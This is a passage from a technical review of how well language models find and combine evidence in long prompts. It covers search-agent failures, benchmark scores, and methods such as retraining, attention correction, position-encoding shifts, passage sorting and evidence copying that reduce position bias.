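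Accuracy fell sharply as the runs got longer, but this alone does not show that length caused the failures. An agent stops once it finds the answer, so the long runs are mostly on hard questions. Xia and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which the agent reported repeated failure or no progress. Inconclusive failures were generally more common at higher shares among runs of similar length, and in longer runs among those with a similar share. Even so, harder questions could produce both long, unsuccessful searches and wrong answers.

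The experiments with changed prompts are stronger evidence. Telling the agent up to twice to keep searching had almost no effect. GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failure on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8%. Replacing the accumulated text with a summary whenever the text reached a certain length had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Length that triggers a summary | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Average tool calls |
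|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0 | 21.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

With summaries at 32,000 tokens, inconclusive failures fell by 51 points, but only about 12 of those points became correct answers. Another 38 became runs that never produced an answer. Lowering the threshold from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens mainly replaced inconclusive failures with runs that gave no answer. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls as it did without summaries. Xia and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to use more computation, because a shorter prompt keeps the agent searching and some of the extra searches succeed.

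Of the seven methods tested, delegation worked best for Qwen3.5-397B. The main agent handed tasks to other agents, which returned only their conclusions. This raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on BrowseComp to 54.0% and GLM-5.0's from 44.6% to 60.0%. GLM-4.7 did better with summaries (49.0%) than with delegation (44.0%). The best methods gained 4 to 6 points on xbench-DeepSearch, another search test, where only 17% to 20% of Qwen3.5-397B's and GLM-4.7's runs had ended inconclusively.

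The researchers also ran the same search eight times without shortening the prompt, discarded runs that ended in doubt or giving up, and took the most common remaining answer. On BrowseComp, this filter raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B's majority vote from 52.7% to 62.3%. Averaged over the three question sets, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and how the researchers chose among the remaining runs. The filter works because an agent that expresses doubt is usually wrong, at least on the harder questions.

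Xia and colleagues did not vary where the evidence appeared in the prompt, so their results do not show how much of the decline comes from position. They also could not analyze closed models, which usually hide their reasoning. Those models do much better on BrowseComp. OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra reports 91.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, jc-aiwiki, an online reference on AI models, lists 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several. The high failure rates of the four open models are therefore weak evidence about the best closed ones, although dividing the work among agents still raised Mythos 5's score.

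### Recent scores with several targets

The table gives scores for recent closed models on two tests, MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR, a model has to reproduce one reply from a long conversation, and in GraphWalks it has to follow the links in a network. The GPT scores come from OpenAI's release page, and the Claude scores come from Agentpedia, a website that quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

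| Test | Length in tokens | Targets | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2 | 256,000 to 512,000 | 8 | GPT-6 Astra 100.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.5 |
| MRCR v2 | 512,000 to 1 million | 8 | GPT-6 Astra 96.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8 |
| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 | varies | Claude Mythos 5 91.1, Claude Opus 4.8 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, search | 1 million | varies | Claude Mythos 5 79.4, Claude Opus 4.8 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | varies | Claude Mythos 5 97.5, Claude Opus 4.8 83.3 |

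The MRCR and GraphWalks scores cannot be used to rank the companies' models against each other, because the tasks differ and OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. The scores may also understate what the newest models can do, because the tested models are predecessors of the current flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

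MRCR tests whether a model can tell eight similar requests apart, but not whether it can combine information from several places. GraphWalks comes closer to testing that. In its "parents" questions, the model has to find which points link directly to a given point, so it can recognize every relevant link from the question alone. In the search questions, it has to find one set of links before it knows which links to look for next.

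### From one passage to several

A model can do very well with one answer passage and still often fail when it needs several. If it finds and uses each piece with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of using all $k$ pieces is

$$p^k$$

| Success with one piece | Two pieces | Four pieces | Ten pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |

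A test with one answer passage per question and a few hundred questions can barely distinguish a model that finds the passage 98% of the time from one that finds it 99.5% of the time. If each question needs ten passages and the models miss each one independently, the gap in how often they find all ten grows to 13 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash found 82.5% of the rows when they were furthest apart. If its misses were also independent, it would have produced a complete list of ten rows only about 15% of the time.

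Real errors are not independent, and models can sometimes fill in a missing step from what they learned in training. In tests by Baker and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's best score on MuSiQue was 56% for questions that need two passages, 59% for three and 60% for four. The questions differed between the groups, but the formula does not predict accuracy from the number of passages alone.

It also treats every piece as equally easy to find, whatever the model has already found. In a chain of evidence, a model that misses the first piece may be unable to recognize the second. A chain requires a new retrieval at every step, and Veseli and colleagues found that position affects reasoning largely because models fail to retrieve the facts.

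The two kinds of GraphWalks question suggest how much having to follow a chain lowers a strong model's score. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower on the search questions than on the parents questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points lower. The search answers may also contain more nodes, so the chain may not explain the whole difference. For the best models, success with one answer passage seems to carry over well to collecting several pieces that the question identifies, but less reliably to questions where each piece is needed to find the next.

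## Attempts to remove the effects

Some methods filter passages, reorder them by retrieval rank or tell the model to ignore irrelevant text, without changing the model. Researchers have also retrained models, corrected their attention and run them in several steps, mostly to make accuracy depend less on where the relevant text appears.

### Training on evidence in every position

An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, blamed the training data. The next word of a text depends mostly on the words just before it, and the instructions in tuning examples usually come at the start. A model therefore gets little practice at finding something important in the middle. Their method, IN2, supplies that practice in four steps:

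1. Take a segment of 128 tokens from a news article.
2. Have GPT-4-Turbo write a question about details in that segment, with its answer.
3. Shuffle the segment among random segments from other articles, to a total of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.
4. Train the model to give the answer from the long text and the question.

Answering another set of questions requires two or more segments of the same article, which the shuffling scatters. An and colleagues created FILM-7B by training Mistral-7B on 1.4 million such examples and 350,000 shorter ones meant to preserve its other abilities.

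| Test | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in 32,000 tokens, average score | 47.3 | 85.9 |
| Lookup in 32,000 tokens, position gap | 56.2 | 13.9 |
| Nine tasks on long documents, average score | 30.6 | 39.9 |
| NarrativeQA, one of the nine | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, short exam questions | 59.3 | 59.2 |

In the lookup tests, the model had to find a sentence from a fragment of it, a function's name from a line of its code, and a database entry from its number. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 79.0 on these tests, with a gap of 32.1.

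On long documents, all six of FILM-7B's question-answering scores rose, by 3 to 23 points, but its three summarization scores rose by at most half a point. The model may have improved partly because it was trained to answer questions, which would help wherever the evidence was in the text. Its training texts contained only random distractors, so it had little training in rejecting passages that look relevant but don't answer the question.

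The training took about 300 GPU days. Training on a fifth of the data brought the lookup average to 80.3, but the gap was still 23.6.

### Learning from the model's own better answers

Later methods need far less data because the model already answers well when the answer passage is in a good position. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, used those answers as training targets. They noticed that wrong answers often result from a single wrong token. In one example, the model wrote "M" where the right answer continued with "W", and it could complete the answer correctly after they changed that letter.

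Their method, Pos2Distill, puts the answer passage first and records the probability of each possible next token. It then moves the passage and trains the model to give the same probabilities. The penalty for a mismatch at one token is

$$\sum_x P_{\text{first}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{first}}(x)}{P_{\text{moved}}(x)}$$

Suppose the model gives "W" a probability of 90% and "M" 10% when the passage comes first, but 40% and 60% when the passage is in the middle. The penalty is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Another term keeps the model from getting worse when the passage comes first.

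With 20 passages from NaturalQuestions, this training raised Mistral-7B's average accuracy across five positions of the answer passage from 64.8% to 71.1%, and cut the gap between positions from 11.8 to 2.8 points. However, accuracy fell by 2 points when the answer passage came first. Training on only 250 examples raised the average to 70.2%. For Qwen2.5-32B with 30 passages, the gap fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

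For questions that need two passages, Wang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning it had generated when both passages came last. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy gap across 12 arrangements on MuSiQue fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points, and its average accuracy with adjacent passages rose from 35.5% to 50.3%. A method that trained on reasoning examples without varying the positions reached 48.6%, with a gap of 9.3 points. Most of the added accuracy therefore seems to come from training on the task, while varying the positions mainly narrowed the gap.

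Ma and colleagues asked what a model learns about position from its training prompts. Developers often build these prompts from a retriever's list, with the hardest distractors first. In an invented example, half of all answer passages look very convincing, as do a quarter of the distractors in first place and a twentieth of those in last place. Looking convincing then doubles the odds that a passage in first place holds the answer, but multiplies the odds by ten for a passage in last place. A model trained on such lists learns to discount passages near the start. If the answer passage is placed at random and the distractors are shuffled, position carries no information, so the best strategy is to ignore it.

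Their own method, ExSD, uses shuffled prompts of this kind to train the model to reproduce the answer it gives when it sees only the answer passage. The table shows Vicuna-7B's accuracy on 452 questions with 20 passages after several kinds of training. "Middle" is the average for the 5th, 10th and 15th places.

| Training | First | Middle | Last | Average of five places | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
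| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Reference answers, retriever's order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| Reference answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Reference answers, plus training to attend to the answer passage | 46.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| Pos2Distill | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |
| ExSD | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

Training on prompts in the retriever's order lowered accuracy by almost 10 points when the answer was in the first document, and shuffling the same prompts avoided nearly all of that loss. This is good evidence for Ma and colleagues' account. Pos2Distill did much worse in their tests than in its original ones, but they reimplemented it with one position per question, while Wang and colleagues recommend four to six.

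ExSD raised the worst score by 7 points, but accuracy rose even more when the relevant text came last, so the position gap was 15.5 points, compared with 12.2 for the untrained model. Ma and colleagues attribute this advantage for the last position to Vicuna's short context window. The gap fell from 15.9 to 8.0 points with a prompt that asked for short answers.

Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, ExSD raised both the average and the worst score in all 12 comparisons. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 4.0 to 5.5 points when passages were in the order a real retriever returned them, a larger gain than most reordering methods have achieved. Training Vicuna-7B took 51 minutes on one GPU and increased its parameter count by only 0.25%. The side effects were small. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. It lost about three times as much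 after training on reference answers, which taught it to reply in about two words.

### Subtracting the bias from attention

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh and colleagues correct the attention weights while the model runs, without training it further. They assume that the attention a passage receives is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its position. To measure the bias, they put the same meaningless passage in each position and record how much attention it gets. They then subtract this from the attention on the real passage in that position to estimate its relevance.

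The numbers in this example are made up. The answer is in the middle one of three passages.

| | First passage | Middle passage | Last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the real passage | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Attention on the dummy in the same place | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Attention after correction | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The middle passage gets the least attention before the correction but has by far the largest difference. The method divides each difference by a temperature, here 0.05, and applies the softmax to get the last row. It then scales the token weights in each passage to match, which leaves the total attention on the three passages at 1.

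The assumption held fairly well in Vicuna-7B. When one passage received more attention than another in one position, it also received more in a second position 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the answer passage was in the middle of 20 passages, it ranked among the top three for 21% of questions by raw attention and 68% by corrected attention. The model therefore had information about relevance that its raw attention obscured.

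The effect on answers was smaller. The table shows accuracy on NaturalQuestions with 20 passages.

| Model | Correction | First | Tenth | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (16K) | no | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna-7B (16K) | yes | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 58.1 |
| Tulu-2-7B | no | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-2-7B | yes | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 53.9 |

Vicuna gained 9 points when the answer was in the middle of the context but lost more than 5 when it was in the first passage, so its average barely changed. The correction also requires an extra run of the model for each position, or 20 runs for 20 passages, and Hsieh and colleagues tested it on only these two small models.

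Ma and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the idea that models need to pay more attention to the right passage. Training Vicuna to attend to the answer passage raised that attention three times as much as ExSD did, but accuracy was no higher. ExSD also worked about equally well when it changed only the values and outputs of attention, not the queries and keys. The rule for matching queries to keys then stayed the same, but earlier layers gave it content that was easier to tell apart.

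### Changing the position numbers

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, first checked how much of the bias remains in two newer models. They gave the models 20, 50 or 100 passages from NaturalQuestions, or about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Passages | Start | One fifth in | Middle | Four fifths in | End |
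|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 |

Llama did best with the answer passage at the end, and its position gap grew from 4 points to 17 as the list of passages got longer. With 100 passages, Qwen did better when the answer passage was at either end than when it was in between. Zehle and Aßenmacher conclude that Qwen's U-shape gets stronger with length, but their measure, a correlation on a scale from −100 to 100, rises only from 1.1 to 3.0, and the position gap hardly changes, from 5.3 points to 5.9.

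CALIOPE changes the position numbers used in the rotary encoding without changing the text or the model's parameters. The most successful variant, Moses, adds 10,000 to the position of every token after the halfway point. In a 16,000-token prompt, the positions then run from 0 to 8,000 and from 18,000 to 26,000, so no passage is in the middle of the range. Of two other variants, one puts the largest gaps between the middle passages and the other puts them between the earliest ones.

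With 100 passages, Moses raised Llama's average over the five places from 34.3% to 50.8% and left a gap of only 2 points, while Qwen's average fell slightly, from 53.9% to 53.0%. On BABILong questions that need two facts, with 8,000 tokens of added text, the pattern reversed, and Qwen rose from 25.3% to 38.3% while Llama fell from 12.5% to 10.8%. The other variants also lowered scores in short prompts. With no added text, Qwen's score fell from 68% to between 55% and 57%.

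It is unclear why Moses helped Llama so much. Moses moves the first half of the passages further from the question, yet accuracy rose by 23 points when the answer passage was at the start. Accuracy also rose by 8 points when the answer passage was at the end, although its distance from the question had not changed. Llama even did better on 100 passages with Moses than on 20 without it. The method must do more than undo a preference for certain positions, perhaps by weakening the competition from the first half.

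The shift adds almost no computation, and its settings were untuned, so it may work better with tuning. But a developer would have to test it on each model and task, because the same change helped in one case and hurt in another. Slower rotation may be a safer option when a developer is training the model anyway. An and colleagues found that a model trained on a fifth of their data had a lookup average of 80.3, and that slower rotation raised it to as much as 84.9, close to the result with all the data.

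### Sorting passages by attention

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, also uses a model's attention weights, but it reorders the passages instead of correcting the weights. The model generates the first token of its answer, and the method adds up the attention from that token to each passage. It then sorts the passages from least to most attention, so the most attended passage is next to the question, and repeats the process several times.

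*Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; published at the ACL conference in July 2026) proposed AttnRank, a method that needs less computation. AttnRank runs about 400 sample prompts to find which positions in the list get the most attention in the model's earliest attention layer. For each new question, it puts the retriever's best passage in the position that gets the most attention, the second-best passage in the position that gets the next most, and so on. The ranking of positions is a fixed property of the model, so new questions need no extra runs.

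They tested ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on five passages per question. The table shows average accuracy.

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| Best passage first | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Best passage last | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| AttnRank | 44.7 | 34.7 |

AttnRank scored about 2 points higher than random order on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Putting the best passage last, which requires no access to the model's attention, achieved nearly half of that gain on HotpotQA and almost all of it on 2WikiMultihopQA.

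The same study found that the favored positions depend on how the text looks. When Yi and colleagues removed the punctuation, capital letters and passage labels from lists of 20 passages, the extra attention at the two ends disappeared. The causal mask was still in place, so it cannot explain the pattern by itself.

If attention sorting needs several rounds only because position distorts the attention, one round should be enough once that distortion is corrected. Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), using Peysakhovich and Lerer's invented biographies, with about 28,000 tokens per prompt and 600 questions per model. They estimated the position bias from the distractors in each prompt and removed it by subtraction or division before sorting.

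| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For LLaMA-2, a single uncorrected round already put the answer passage at or near the end, so there was nothing for the correction to improve. For YaRN, which strongly favors late text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five.

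This suggests that a distant passage has a weaker relevance signal as well as a lower starting level of attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer passage gets 10 units more attention than a typical distractor near the end of the prompt but only 1 unit more near the start, and that attention varies randomly between passages by about 1 unit everywhere. Subtracting the bias still leaves an answer passage near the start with a lead of only 1 unit, which many other passages can match by chance. Dividing by the bias doesn't help, because it enlarges the lead and the random variation by the same factor. Moving the passage part of the way to the end increases its lead, so the next round can place it better.

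Tang and colleagues did not measure the signal directly, and a poor estimate of the bias could also explain the result. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote the paper, with human review. The system chose the correction's settings using the test questions, which should have made the correction look better than it is, so its failure is more convincing than a success would have been.

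Repeated sorting does not always work either. *Found in the Middle* reports that it raised Vicuna's average on NaturalQuestions with 20 passages from 56.6% to 62.9%, but lowered Tulu's from 46.3% to 44.6%. Vicuna's gain was larger than with the attention correction. The biographies have random distractors, while NaturalQuestions has hard distractors, which can also attract attention and be sorted to the end.

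### Copying out the evidence first

Du and colleagues instead tried to remove the effect of length. They first asked the model to copy out all the relevant information from the long prompt. They then gave it a new prompt containing only the copied information and the question, so the model answered without the long text in its context.

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with unrelated essays between the evidence and the question.

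| Tokens of essays | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Answering from the copy | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

At 26,250 tokens, copying nearly doubled accuracy. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there were no essays to remove, so part of the benefit comes from restating the problem. Faulty copies probably caused the drop in accuracy from 76.2% to 66.7%. If every faulty copy led to a wrong answer, about one copy in eight would have lost information needed for the answer.

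Copying helped GPT-4o less. On two question-answering tests from the RULER benchmark, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder test at 32,000 tokens. Copying made no difference on the easier test at 128,000 tokens.

The method fails when the model copies the wrong text, because the second prompt gives the model no way to recover. Du and colleagues report that open models did worse on RULER with copying than without it, so they published no scores for those models. Finding the right text to copy was easy in the arithmetic test because the evidence was a single block at the start of the prompt. With hard distractors, the model has to decide which passage to copy and often chooses the wrong one.

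Thinking before answering may bring a similar benefit. *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning depended less on position than the original models did.

### Gains and costs compared

The table gives each method's gain in percentage points. Where a test varied the position of the answer, the gain is averaged over positions. Because the tests differ, the figures show the rough size of each gain but can't be used to rank the methods.

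| Method | Gain | Extra computation | Needs access to the model's weights | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2 | 9.3 on nine long-document tasks | About 300 GPU days, once | Yes | 7 billion parameters |
| Pos2Distill | 6.3 for Mistral-7B, 20 passages | A short training run, once | Yes | 32 billion |
| ExSD | 8.7 for Vicuna-7B, 20 passages | Under an hour on one GPU, once | Yes | 32 billion |
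| Attention correction | 1.5 and 7.6 for two models, 20 passages | One extra run per passage | Yes | 7 billion |
| Moses | 16.5 and −0.9 for two models, 100 passages | Almost none | Yes | 14 billion |
| AttnRank | About 2, five passages | About 400 sample prompts, once | Yes, to measure attention | 13 billion |
| Attention sorting, five rounds | 22.7 and 34.8 for two models, 28,000 tokens | Five rounds of sorting and answering | Yes, to measure attention | 7 billion |
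| Copying the evidence | 31.2 for Mistral-7B at 26,000 tokens, 0 to 4 for GPT-4o | Writing the copy and one short prompt | No | GPT-4o |

The models that gained the most scored only around 35% without help, so their gains are little evidence of how much a model that starts at 85% would improve. None of these studies tested a flagship model from 2026. Outside researchers can't change the weights of the closed flagship models or read their attention, so copying is the only one of these methods that a developer could use with them.

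Such methods may also gain little on easy prompts. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 had position gaps below 3 points in English, so even a method that raised every position to the level of the best one would add less than 3 points to their average. DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap in Arabic, which leaves more room for improvement.

For a small open model that has to read many similar passages, retraining on shuffled prompts has the best evidence behind it. It helped at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, and worked when passages were in the order a real retriever returned them. It also needs no extra computation when the model answers.
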